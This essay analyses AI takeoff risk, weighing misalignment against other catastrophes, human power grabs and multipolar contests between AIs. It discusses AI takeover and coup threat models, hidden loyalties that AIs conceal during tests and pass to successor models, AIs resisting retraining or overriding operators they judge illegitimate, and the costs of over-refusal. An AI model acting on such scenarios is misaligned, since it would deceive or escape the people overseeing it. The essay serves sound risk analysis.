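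Asteroids add very little risk over a short transition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that all natural causes together have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. Over five weeks, that is less than one in nine million. The state risks that could compete with misalignment are ones that people create, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and nobody knows nearly as well how likely those are.

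Bostrom judged the state risks before AI to be low compared with the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his chapter, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect about 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation that has spread through space, so something must usually prevent this. If the obstacle lies in our future, it probably isn't a misaligned superintelligence, which would also spread visibly through space. Amodei concludes that other dangers, especially ones that come before AI, deserve more weight. But the obstacle may lie in our past, since life may almost never begin. One commenter adds that an AI could destroy its makers and never leave their planet. Amodei's argument is a reason to be less sure that λ is low, but it doesn't provide an estimate of λ.

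### When the hazard is higher

The hazard may be much higher than 1% a year in a world with nearly superhuman AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists ways such systems could make the world more dangerous before anyone deploys a superintelligence. They could spread the ability to make bioweapons, control vast swarms of drones, disrupt politics, or raise the stakes between countries enough to start a major war. He thinks that if death rates change dramatically around that time, they are more likely to rise than to fall, because new medicines have to go through long trials before they save many lives.

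The table shows the chance of a catastrophe from other causes at two levels of hazard. The last column gives the hazard at which those causes would be as dangerous as a 20% step risk.

| Length of takeoff | At 1% a year | At 50% a year | Hazard needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.5% | 99% | 2.2% a year |
| 1 year | 1.0% | 39% | 22% a year |
| 6 months | 0.5% | 22% | 45% a year |
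| 5 weeks | 0.1% | 5% | 232% a year |
| 10 days | 0.03% | 1.4% | 814% a year |

(A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 100% a year. At 232%, people could expect to last about five months on average.)

If other causes carried a combined hazard of 50% a year, misalignment would still be about four times as dangerous as all of them together in a five-week takeoff. In a six-month takeoff, which fits the 2025 estimates better, the other causes would be slightly more dangerous than misalignment. But 50% a year is extreme, and at 10% a year the other causes would add only about a 5% risk over six months. A short takeoff can therefore leave little time for other risks even if the hazard rises a lot, at least if we count only the takeoff itself and ignore the years that people may spend with weaker AI beforehand.

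A hazard that rises as AI improves doesn't change this much, either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world in which the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. The accumulated hazard is then the hazard at each level of technology, δ(*A*), multiplied by the time spent at that level:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

where *A* is the level of technology and *Ȧ* is how fast it is rising. The chance of surviving is *e*^(−*X*). If a takeoff passes through the same levels ten times as fast, the accumulated hazard is a tenth as large, even if the most dangerous level is terrifying while it lasts. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because a constant hazard makes a catastrophe certain in the end. In one of their examples, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from a starting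 point of 65%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It models a world run by advanced AI in which the risk of extinction rises with consumption, so faster growth makes each year more dangerous. The two models differ on whether growth eventually makes people safer. If the economy keeps growing and nobody reduces the danger, faster growth means reaching dangerous levels of consumption sooner and staying at or above them. A fast takeoff shortens people's exposure to risk only if they are safer once it ends.

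### Dangers that come with each invention

Some dangers come from inventing a technology, not from living with it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mention that the economist Charles Jones compared developing risky technology to playing Russian roulette, and that Bostrom compared it to drawing balls from an urn in which a few would destroy whoever drew them. Slides by Trammell and Aschenbrenner from January 2025 give as examples an advanced virology laboratory and an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. If each experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, doing them all sooner does not change the total risk.

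Their model covers this case by making the hazard proportional to *Ȧ*^ζ, where *Ȧ* is the speed of progress and ζ measures how strongly the danger responds to it. If safety policy stays the same, going through the same inventions *s* times as fast multiplies the accumulated hazard by *s*^(ζ − 1). When ζ is 0, danger builds up with time, as in Bostrom's state risks. When ζ is 1, danger depends only on what people invent. When ζ is above 1, inventions are more dangerous if they arrive close together.

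Suppose a century of inventions at the normal pace has an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe (a cumulative hazard of 0.2).

| Time taken by the same inventions | ζ = 0 | ζ = 0.5 | ζ = 1 | ζ = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 10 years | 2% | 6% | 18% | 33% |
| 6 months | 0.1% | 1.4% | 18% | 62% |
| 5 weeks | 0.02% | 0.6% | 18% | 80% |

The case for Exclusion assumes that ζ is 0. If ζ is 1, a short takeoff removes none of the danger, and if ζ is even slightly above 1, other risks can easily exceed a 20% risk of misalignment.

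Different dangers probably depend on the length of the transition in different ways. A recipe for a pathogen may stay on the internet until somebody uses it, so the danger grows with time. A laboratory accident during the first test of a new virus can happen about once per invention, so that risk grows with the number of inventions. War over a shift in the balance of power becomes more likely when the shift is fast, because a country that is falling behind has less time to negotiate and more reason to strike first. A short takeoff is therefore a better reason to rule out misuse by terrorists, who need time to obtain a weapon and plan an attack, than to rule out accidents or war.

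Good policy could reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people in richer societies will give up more consumption for safety, and that some precautions protect against many dangers at once. For instance, monitoring wastewater can give early warning of a pandemic from any of a dozen laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. In their model, a well-chosen policy can make faster progress safer even when ζ is somewhat above 1. In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. But they warn that faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation" (quoted in *Strategy*, a 2026 newsletter article by 2PM about the revision), which means that doubling the number of experiments more than doubles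 the danger.

Defenders of the misalignment argument can't easily rely on this effect of policy. If institutions can't respond in time, as the Speed premise holds, they also can't tighten safety rules as new dangers appear. An example from the 2024 paper fits their case better. In it, safeguards improve on a fixed schedule, and the hazard at time *t* is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. Speeding up technology alone can then remove any chance of surviving forever. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the safeguards improve fast enough to leave some chance, but if it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, a catastrophe is certain.

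### A century of technology in ten years

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the strongest case that a short transition would bring many other dangers. They estimate that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect that once the two totals are similar, research will speed up enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than a decade.

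MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the changes of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In that scenario, about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that if the decision had been made within 24 hours, it would have been quite different and much riskier. Since people wouldn't think or negotiate any faster, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

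The coming decade could bring several new kinds of weapon. Synthetic pathogens might spread faster than natural ones and kill nearly everyone they infect. Armed drones could be the size of a large beetle, and one aircraft hangar would hold enough of them to attack everyone on Earth. A much larger industrial base could build much larger nuclear arsenals. Machines that assemble objects from individual molecules could make all of these weapons and others nobody has thought of. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the yearly risk of a global catastrophe to rise significantly and stay high "for many years".

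MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the reply that alignment is the only problem that needs solving before the first superintelligence arrives. If that system is misaligned, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. For example, there is little point in spending more today on a slow search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far better.

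But some problems may arrive before an aligned superintelligence can help. AI may be able to damage public debate before it can advise anyone on repairing it. Other problems come later but need early action, since countries can take years to negotiate a treaty and are setting norms for autonomous weapons now. Governments may also have a superintelligent adviser and not use it because of procurement rules, privacy concerns, or dislike of its advice.

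These are good reasons to prepare for more than misalignment, but they don't show that a century of new weapons would arrive during the takeoff. The paper covers roughly a decade, while a software explosion might last six months. Most of the weapons would need physical experiments and factories, and, as Luuk argues, there are limits to how much intelligence can speed those up. In a five-week takeoff, nearly all the weapons would have to come after a superintelligence exists.

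How dangerous inventions would be after the takeoff depends on whether the superintelligence helps manage their risks. Suppose a five-week takeoff has a 20% risk of misalignment, and a century's worth of inventions follows with the 18% risk from the table. Those inventions can cause a catastrophe only if the takeoff goes well, so they add 14.5 percentage points, and misalignment makes up about 58% of the total risk. Now suppose an aligned superintelligence removes nine-tenths of the accumulated hazard from the inventions. They then add only 1.6 points, and misalignment's share rises to 93%. The takeoff is equally short in both cases, so the difference comes from the superintelligence's help, which depends on who controls it and what they want.

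### When speed changes the step risk

It is also doubtful that the risk of misalignment is fixed at 20%. It probably depends on how long the transition takes, since a fast takeoff leaves developers less time to find an AI's faults. The EA Forum's entry allows for this, as it says only that a step risk doesn't *generally* depend on the transition's length.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom models how the risk might fall with time. Until there is an AI able to transform the world, safety researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that. A project that deployed its AI immediately would miss the period of fastest progress.

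Waiting leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. Suppose the risk of misalignment starts at 40% and halves with every six months of safety work, while other causes of catastrophe have a hazard of 10% a year. The figures below assume that a catastrophe from another cause would end the project before misalignment could make it fail.

| Time before the critical try | Misalignment | Other causes | Total risk | Misalignment's share |
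|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 35% | 1% | 36% | 97% |
| 6 months | 19% | 5% | 24% | 80% |
| 1 year | 9% | 10% | 19% | 49% |
| 2 years | 2% | 18% | 20% | 10% |

Misalignment makes up a much larger share of the risk in a fast takeoff because other causes have less time to do harm and developers have less time to make the AI safe. The second effect matters more here. Shortening the takeoff from one year to five weeks removes about nine percentage points of other risk but adds about 26 points of misalignment risk. If this is roughly right, the argument can hold even if other risks aren't tiny, because a fast takeoff could make misalignment the main danger mostly by making it more likely.

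Total risk is lowest after about fifteen months. Bostrom explains this with a simple model by Binder (2021), in which the best time to go ahead is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. If one more year would raise the chance of a safe transition from 80% to 84%, a proportional gain of about 5%, waiting is worthwhile only if the other dangers have a hazard below about 5% for that year.

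The table's figures hold only if people use the time well. If Yudkowsky is right that the worst faults stay hidden until an AI can take over, the risk of misalignment might fall only from 40% to 35% in two years. Waiting would then mostly add other risks, though misalignment would still be the larger danger. Bostrom also warns that a pause would expose people for longer to the AI that already exists. His recommended waiting times don't settle this question, because he weighs misalignment against the deaths of people now alive, including about 170,000 a day from ageing, disease and other causes. Someone concerned only with humanity's survival would often have reason to wait longer.

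### Why gradual erosion needs more time

A short takeoff reduces the risk of a gradual erosion of human influence more than it reduces the risk of misuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise a scenario from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues in which AI makes people less and less necessary to governments, economies and culture, and people voluntarily hand over one role after another because AI is better at it.

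The exposure formula fits such a process poorly. It describes a catastrophe that could happen at any moment, such as an accidental missile launch, whereas erosion requires a long series of decisions by employers, officials and voters. Suppose AI first takes over most jobs, then most of the work of government, and finally the decisions about how people may use and restrict AI. If each of these three stages takes two years on average, the whole process takes six on average. The table compares it with a single random event that also takes six years on average to occur.

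| Time available | Single random event | Three-stage erosion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 81% | 88% |
| 6 months | 8% | 0.2% |
| 5 weeks | 1.6% | 0.002% |

(The length of each stage is random, with the same chance of ending at any moment.)

Erosion and the single event are about equally likely over ten years. Over six months, erosion is about forty times less likely, because all three of its stages would have to go unusually fast. A terrorist plot also has stages, but AI could probably shorten them more than it could shorten political and social change.

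Human control could still erode quickly inside the leading project. A few managers who want to keep up with their AI's research could hand most of their decisions to it within weeks, without waiting for the rest of society. If the AI had the wrong goals and used those powers to take over, the catastrophe would count as misalignment, even though people had given up control voluntarily.

Erosion could also begin after the takeoff. Suppose the first superintelligence does whatever its users ask, and they ask it to run their companies, write their laws and settle their disputes. Unless somebody asks it to prevent this, the users might within ten years no longer understand any of these tasks well enough to take them back. The short takeoff would then only have postponed erosion.

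## When the winner obeys its owners

An AI is intent-aligned if it does what its operators want, whether that is good or bad. People who worry about takeoff often assume intent alignment would end the danger, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this "all or nothing" view.

In a concentrated takeoff, only the people who run the winning project could use such a system. No terrorist or rival state would have an AI to match theirs, which is one reason given for expecting little misuse. But the courts, legislators and generals who would normally stop a group from seizing power wouldn't have one either. In a fast takeoff, they might not know what the group's AI could do until it was too late to object.

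### How a few people could seize power

Anyone who tries to seize power normally depends on many other people, who can refuse to help. The Soviet hardliners' coup attempt of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI could remove this protection.

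A leader could use AIs to replace the soldiers, police and officials who might refuse orders. If the AIs obey whoever heads the institution, the leader no longer has to persuade anybody. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives the example of AI tax officials that wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government ordered them to target its opponents. No country could automate its army in ten days, so in a very short takeoff this works only where AI already controls many of the weapons.

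An insider could also give an AI a hidden loyalty, so that it seemed to serve all its users but secretly served one person, perhaps an executive, an engineer or a foreign spy. If the AI helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and a government might later install those successors in its army without knowing about the loyalty. Developers who look for such a loyalty face much the same problem as with a treacherous turn, because the AI has reason to behave well during tests. In this case, though, a person put the hidden goal there and may be helping to conceal it.

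The third mechanism is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the strongest AI to themselves. They could use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons. In 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. The head of a project that was far ahead could use as many to take over a government whose own advisers had no comparable AI. Exclusive access is the mechanism that best fits a software explosion, because it doesn't require robots or a public that already relies on the AI.

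Owners might gain control without a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading company could buy up scarce minerals and the best sites for power stations, file huge numbers of patents, and use its influence to write regulations in its favour. Each step could be legal, and the company might still end up with more power than any government could take back.

They also expect humans to try to seize power before an AI takeover happens. Seizing power requires less capable AI when people who already have some power are helping, so AI of intermediate ability might be enough. A later superintelligence couldn't restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it.

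### When misalignment is the larger risk

Let *m* be the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment, and let *a* be the chance that the owners of an aligned system abuse it to the same degree. They can abuse an aligned system only if they have one, so the overall chance of abuse is (1 − *m*)*a*. Misalignment is the larger risk when *m* > (1 − *m*)*a*, or

*m* > *a*/(1 + *a*).

If *a* is 0.3, misalignment is the larger risk only when *m* exceeds about 0.23. Proponents usually make the stronger claim that misalignment makes up nearly all the danger. The last column shows how high *m* would have to be for misalignment to make up 90% of the two risks combined.

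| Chance that owners abuse an aligned AI | Misalignment is the larger risk above | Misalignment is 90% of the danger above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 30% | 23% | 73% |
| 60% | 38% | 84% |

The threshold in the middle column can't exceed 50%, so someone who thinks misalignment is more likely than not can rank it first without knowing anything about the owners. But if the chance of misalignment is 20%, the figure used earlier to illustrate a step risk, a 30% chance that the owners would abuse an obedient AI makes them the larger danger, at 24% (80% × 30%).

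Progress on alignment also replaces some of the risk of misalignment with a risk of abuse, because the owners are more likely to have an AI that obeys them. If *a* is 30% and research cuts *m* from 40% to 10%, the chance of abuse rises from 18% to 27%. The total risk still falls from 58% to 37%, so the research is well worth doing.

Nobody has a good estimate of *a*. American restraint during the early nuclear monopoly is some evidence that *a* is low, but the monopoly lasted only four years, and the temptation to abuse a superintelligence could last much longer. If there is a 2% chance each year that the current owners or their successors abuse their control, the chance over twenty years is about 33%. This is a state risk that begins when the takeoff ends, so a shorter takeoff doesn't reduce it.

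### Whether rule by people would be less bad

The formula treats the two outcomes as equally bad. Many people would object that even a cruel ruler would probably keep some people alive and share some of other people's values, whereas a misaligned AI might leave nothing of worth.

Davidson questions this in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He thinks future AIs will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from them. Developers, by contrast, can watch an AI constantly and try to reward only good behaviour. But the relevant comparison is between an AI that seizes power and a person who does.

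That restriction can reverse the result. Suppose we could score everyone's values on a single scale, AIs scored higher on average but varied more, and anyone who scored below −2 would seize power given the chance. (The scores follow a normal distribution, and all the figures are invented.)

| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share below −2 | Average score of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
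| People | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |

The average AI is better than the average person, but the average AI that takes over is worse than the average person who does.

Davidson thinks this picture is misleading, because whether an AI seizes power depends more on its respect for laws and other people's authority than on how good its goals are. An AI that took over might still have learned some kindness in training, even though its training in obedience had failed. The people most willing to seize power are disproportionately callous and manipulative, and some are vengeful or sadistic. An AI with strange goals would be less likely than they are to hurt people for its own satisfaction. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though he presents the essay as a rough note.

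Davidson's case depends heavily on how developers train future AIs. Much of the evidence comes from chatbots trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. He accepts that later systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, and might then use the future for something almost worthless to people. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Anyone who accepts Misalignment by default should probably agree with them, since under that premise training AIs to be kind fails too.

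The formula can also account for differences in severity. If abuse by the owners is *s* times as bad as a misaligned takeover, misalignment is the more serious risk when *m* > *sa*/(1 + *sa*). With *a* at 0.3, the threshold falls to about 13% if abuse is half as bad and to 3% if it is a tenth as bad. If abuse is twice as bad, the threshold rises to about 38%. People who agree about every probability may therefore still disagree about which risk is larger, because they differ on how bad a dictatorship is compared with extinction.

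Human rule might also end sooner, because dictators die, their supporters desert them, and their heirs quarrel, though advanced AI would weaken all of these limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that institutions have survived for centuries partly because people could copy their constitutions and scriptures unchanged, and that AI could let a regime copy its loyal officials in the same way. Better surveillance and lie detection would help it find dissenters. Cutting a regime's chance of falling each year from 5% to 0.1% would raise its average lifespan from twenty years to a thousand. A human ruler could still have a change of heart, which is an advantage over an AI that protects its goals from change, though nobody could rely on it happening.

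### Training an AI to refuse

Developers could try to lower *a* by training AIs to refuse orders that would help someone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a section on this. Barak shares the aim but thinks relying on a model's character to prevent such concentrations of power is "doomed to fail".

His practical objection is that an AI usually can't tell what its work is for. A soldier can go home, read the news and talk to neighbours, but an AI in a classified system sees only what its users show it. Armed forces also need systems that follow clear and predictable rules, so they will press for models that refuse less.

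A simple calculation shows how strong that pressure could be. Suppose an AI receives 100,000 sensitive orders, of which 100 are part of a power grab. It refuses 90 of those, but also 2% of the legitimate orders, or about 2,000. About 96% of its refusals are then mistakes. Even a well-meaning government would want to remove such a safeguard, and one with bad intentions could cite the same mistakes as its reason for doing so.

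Barak also objects in principle. He thinks Edward Snowden's disclosures improved civil liberties in the United States, but he wouldn't want an AI to decide for itself to leak classified information. An AI that acts against its operators whenever it judges them illegitimate is safe only if its judgement is good, and a mistaken judgement would be a form of misalignment. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI told to obey both the US Constitution and the president should do if an order might violate the Constitution, and how confident it would need to be before refusing.

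An AI that only refuses to help with a coup is less dangerous than one that resists its owners, because refusing doesn't give it any power. But if it also lets its owners retrain it, they can train the refusal away. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for creating pandemic agents. The owners of a superintelligence would have its parameters too, and much more money. An AI that resisted such retraining would protect the public from bad owners, but it could also resist good owners trying to correct a fault.

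Refusal training is still worthwhile if it lowers one risk by more than it raises the other. If *m* is 10% and *a* is 30%, the total risk is 37%. Training that cuts *a* to 10% would then reduce the total as long as *m* stays below 30%. Training an AI to decline certain tasks probably wouldn't raise *m* that much, but training it to act on its own against people it considered tyrants might.

The safeguard works best when no one person can remove it. A company could require several people, including outsiders, to approve any change to its most capable AI, and outsiders could check the model for hidden loyalties. Barak would rather rely on this kind of oversight than on an AI's conscience. He suggests using AIs as monitors because they can read huge numbers of documents, and showing them secrets is safer because an overseer can erase their memories afterwards. He also wants legislatures, the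 press and ordinary citizens to have powerful AI of their own.

A fast, concentrated takeoff would undermine the last part of this plan, because by definition nobody outside the winning project would have an AI as strong as the winner's. Oversight would have to be in place before the takeoff began. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people might agree to it then but not later. While nobody knows who will win, the United States and China could both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it has no reason to share. Likewise, a company's executives may accept strict limits on their power while a rival could still win and be the one to benefit if there were no limits.

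### Whether alignment has to come first anyway

Another reply, from commenters on *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, a 2022 essay that considers deliberate human misuse the larger danger, is that nobody can rule the world with a superintelligence that doesn't obey them, so people must solve alignment before they need to worry about its owners. One commenter argued that to stop an AI from obeying harmful commands, people must first make it controllable and then make sure that only people with good intentions control it.

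This is right about superintelligence, but it doesn't establish which risk is larger. The formula already assumes that owners can abuse a system only after alignment succeeds, and abuse is still the larger risk whenever *m* is below the threshold. Nielsen also argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence confers, and that much alignment work speeds progress towards dangerous capabilities. In a concentrated takeoff, research that makes an AI do what its operators want also makes it useful to an operator who wants to rule.

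A human power grab could also come first. The 2022 essay criticises a 15% estimate of the risk from loss of control for assuming that humanity first survives people's deliberate use of weaker AI. If a power grab has probability *a* of happening before the first critical try, and would be permanent, misalignment is the larger risk only when (1 − *a*)*m* > *a*, or *m* > *a*/(1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.3, the threshold for *m* rises from 0.23 to 0.43.

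A commenter objected that misuse of weaker AI could come first in this sense only if it were an existential catastrophe, which they thought unlikely. This is a good answer to most of the essay's examples, such as terrorism and election manipulation, but it is less convincing for a coup, because a group that seized a leading country could go on to control the first superintelligence.

But the group might not keep control. To seize power with AI, the plotters would have to trust it with weapons and secrets, and they couldn't ask their usual staff to supervise it without revealing the plot. If the AI had goals of its own, the plotters would have removed most of the obstacles to its takeover. Some attempted coups would therefore end in an AI takeover, so the two risks aren't as separate as they are in the formulas. If the AI could have kept power but handed it to the plotters, that would at least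 be some evidence that alignment had worked.

Guarding against one danger can also increase another. A company that trusts itself and worries mainly about what its rivals would do with superintelligence has a reason to finish first, even if that leaves less time for alignment. Governments face a similar conflict when they restrict access to powerful AI, because keeping it from terrorists also leaves it in fewer hands. Barak therefore wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks.

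### The argument of November 2026 over handing decisions to AI

Some people would avoid rule by a few owners by giving authority to the AI itself. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that once AI is demonstrably better than people at preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

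Executives at other companies objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had criticised the idea in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted in November into *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay giving his own views. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people in the industry accept such a future because they think it inevitable, not because they think it good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes one such person, an employee of a large AI company. He didn't prefer rule by a benevolent AI, but he saw no other option after superintelligence and thought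 it much better than everyone dying.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the Axios account of his position, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task by itself, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its reporting.

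Altman, Wang and Amodei all said publicly that they wanted people to stay in charge. But if one company had the only superintelligence, those people could be its executives, and a promise to keep AI under human control would not prevent that. Amodei's appeal to democratic processes comes closer to addressing the problem, but elected governments would need some way to check a company whose AI was far more capable than theirs.

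## When several projects take off at once

The danger of rule by one company's executives depends on that company having the only superintelligence, but several companies or countries might build one within days of each other. Speed and Concentration are separate premises, so there are four kinds of takeoff, each either fast or slow and either concentrated or not.

| | One project pulls far ahead | Several projects stay comparable |
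|---|---|---|
| Too fast for institutions to respond | Yudkowsky's FOOM, Bostrom's fast takeoff | Critch's "flash war" and "flash economy", Hanson's fast-growing economy |
| Slower | Kokotajlo's soft takeoff with one winner | Christiano's slow takeoff |

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch drew a similar table in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* and wrote only about the right-hand column.

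Most writers have the top left or the bottom right in mind. Kokotajlo describes people who reject the idea of a single exploding AI and conclude that growth will be continuous and spread among many projects. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, says in a note that slow takeoffs are likely to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power. In the comments on Grace's reading guide, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would give somebody a decisive strategic advantage. Without changes that fast, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

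Hanson expects explosive growth without a single winner, and therefore fits neither group. Few governments could keep up with an economy that doubles within months, so his forecast belongs in the top right.

There are good reasons to expect a fast takeoff to be concentrated. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project that maps disagreements about AI risk, explains that fast progress gives followers less time to imitate the leader. It also makes discoveries more valuable to use than to sell, which encourages secrecy. But even in an intelligence explosion, progress could speed up everywhere at once, and then no project would pull ahead.

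### How a shared takeoff could happen

The leaders might start almost level, as Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be in mathematics in November 2026. Theft or publication could also let a follower catch up. In one of Critch's stories, a company publishes software that bargains on its users' behalf. Within 60 days, dozens of automated organisations are running on it, and many of them later start their own AI research programmes.

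One intelligence explosion could also trigger others. A company whose AI had just made large advances might sell access to it, and rivals could use that access to improve their own models. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* lists easy trade in code as one reason to expect several comparable systems.

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms sees no reason why several AIs couldn't take off roughly in parallel. He accepts that an extremely rapid takeoff might let the first mover seize everything, and he thinks this is Yudkowsky's default guess. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for several AIs. They write that their book could have told a story about thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day to turn on people, and that it is hard to say whether one AI would come to dominate.

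The opposing view is that once AIs do most of the research, the project with slightly better AIs improves them slightly faster, and the gap grows until one project is clearly ahead. On this view, several projects stay level only if there is no explosion, perhaps because chips are too scarce. That seems unlikely to people who expect running an AI to keep taking much less compute than training it, since a project could then put huge numbers of copies to work.

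How much a small difference in speed matters depends on whether progress accelerates. In the table below, two projects start on the same day with equally good software, but one takes 10% longer to make each improvement. Both stop after 40 doublings, Forethought's estimate of how much software can improve.

| Pace of progress | Leader finishes | Follower finishes | Largest gap in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
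| Steady, doubling every 4 days | Day 160 | Day 176 | 12 times |
| Accelerating, with a return of 1.2 and a first round of 20 days | Day 153 | Day 168 | About a million times |

With steady progress, the gap is about a third of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so both projects could probably defend themselves. With accelerating progress, the gap is enormous, but the follower still catches up about two weeks after the leader finishes. The example also assumes that the follower never copies anything. Compounding is therefore a good reason to expect a temporary leader, but whether that leader becomes the only winner depends on what it can do in two weeks.

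### What decides between one winner and several

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model that contest. They assume that the first power-seeking AI will try to disable its rivals permanently, and that later ones will try to protect themselves. *A* is the time needed to prepare an attack, *D* the time needed to prepare a defence, *L* the second AI's lag behind the first, and *T* the length of the takeoff, which is the same for both. The first AI can attack at time *T* + *A*, and the second is safe from time *L* + *T* + *D*. A single AI wins if

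*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or *A* < *L* + *D*.

The chance of a single winner does not depend on the length of the takeoff. If an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 days, and the second AI is 60 days behind, a single winner is almost certain. If an attack takes about 30 days, with the same defence time, and the second AI is 15 days behind, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the chance at about 0.3%. In another example, someone who expects the second AI to be months behind, but attacks and defences to take days, should put the chance at 92% or higher.

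This result seems to contradict Bostrom, who thought that a takeoff that speeds up near the end would favour the frontrunner. The model can't represent his reason, because it assumes that timing alone determines whether an attack succeeds, however much stronger the attacker is. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that the shape of the takeoff could matter if relative strength also affected the outcome.

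Speed can also affect the outcome by shortening the time needed to prepare an attack or a defence. The lag is largely fixed before the takeoff begins, when people still do much of the work. If the AIs in the second example worked ten times as fast, an attack would take 3 days and a defence a few hours, but the lag would still be 15 days, so the first AI would win easily. In this model, a short takeoff needn't produce a single winner, but the abilities that make a takeoff short probably help the leader.

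Attack may also be easier than defence at first, because an attacker needs only one flaw in a rival's software that the rival hasn't fixed. If each side has time to find only one flaw, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. With enough effort, the defender can find and fix nearly all the flaws, so the advantage may later shift to defence.

Additional rivals make a single winner less likely. An AI with an independent 80% chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 33% chance of defeating them all, and it has to divide its resources among the attacks. It may also not know whether it is ahead, which gives it more reason to build defences first, because a stronger rival could destroy it while it prepares to attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest keeping AIs uncertain about their rivals' abilities for this reason. They are less sure about encouraging more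 projects, because that would also make it harder for people to agree not to build power-seeking AIs.

### Cooperation and conflict among AIs

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. A single winner would give humanity a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas in a large population about 10% of the AIs would be aligned. People might also keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do.

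The comparison assumes that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If all the projects use the same training method and it fails, there may be no aligned AIs, just as copies of one model can share a fault. Even if the chances are independent, two aligned AIs out of twenty might not be able to protect anyone from the other eighteen.

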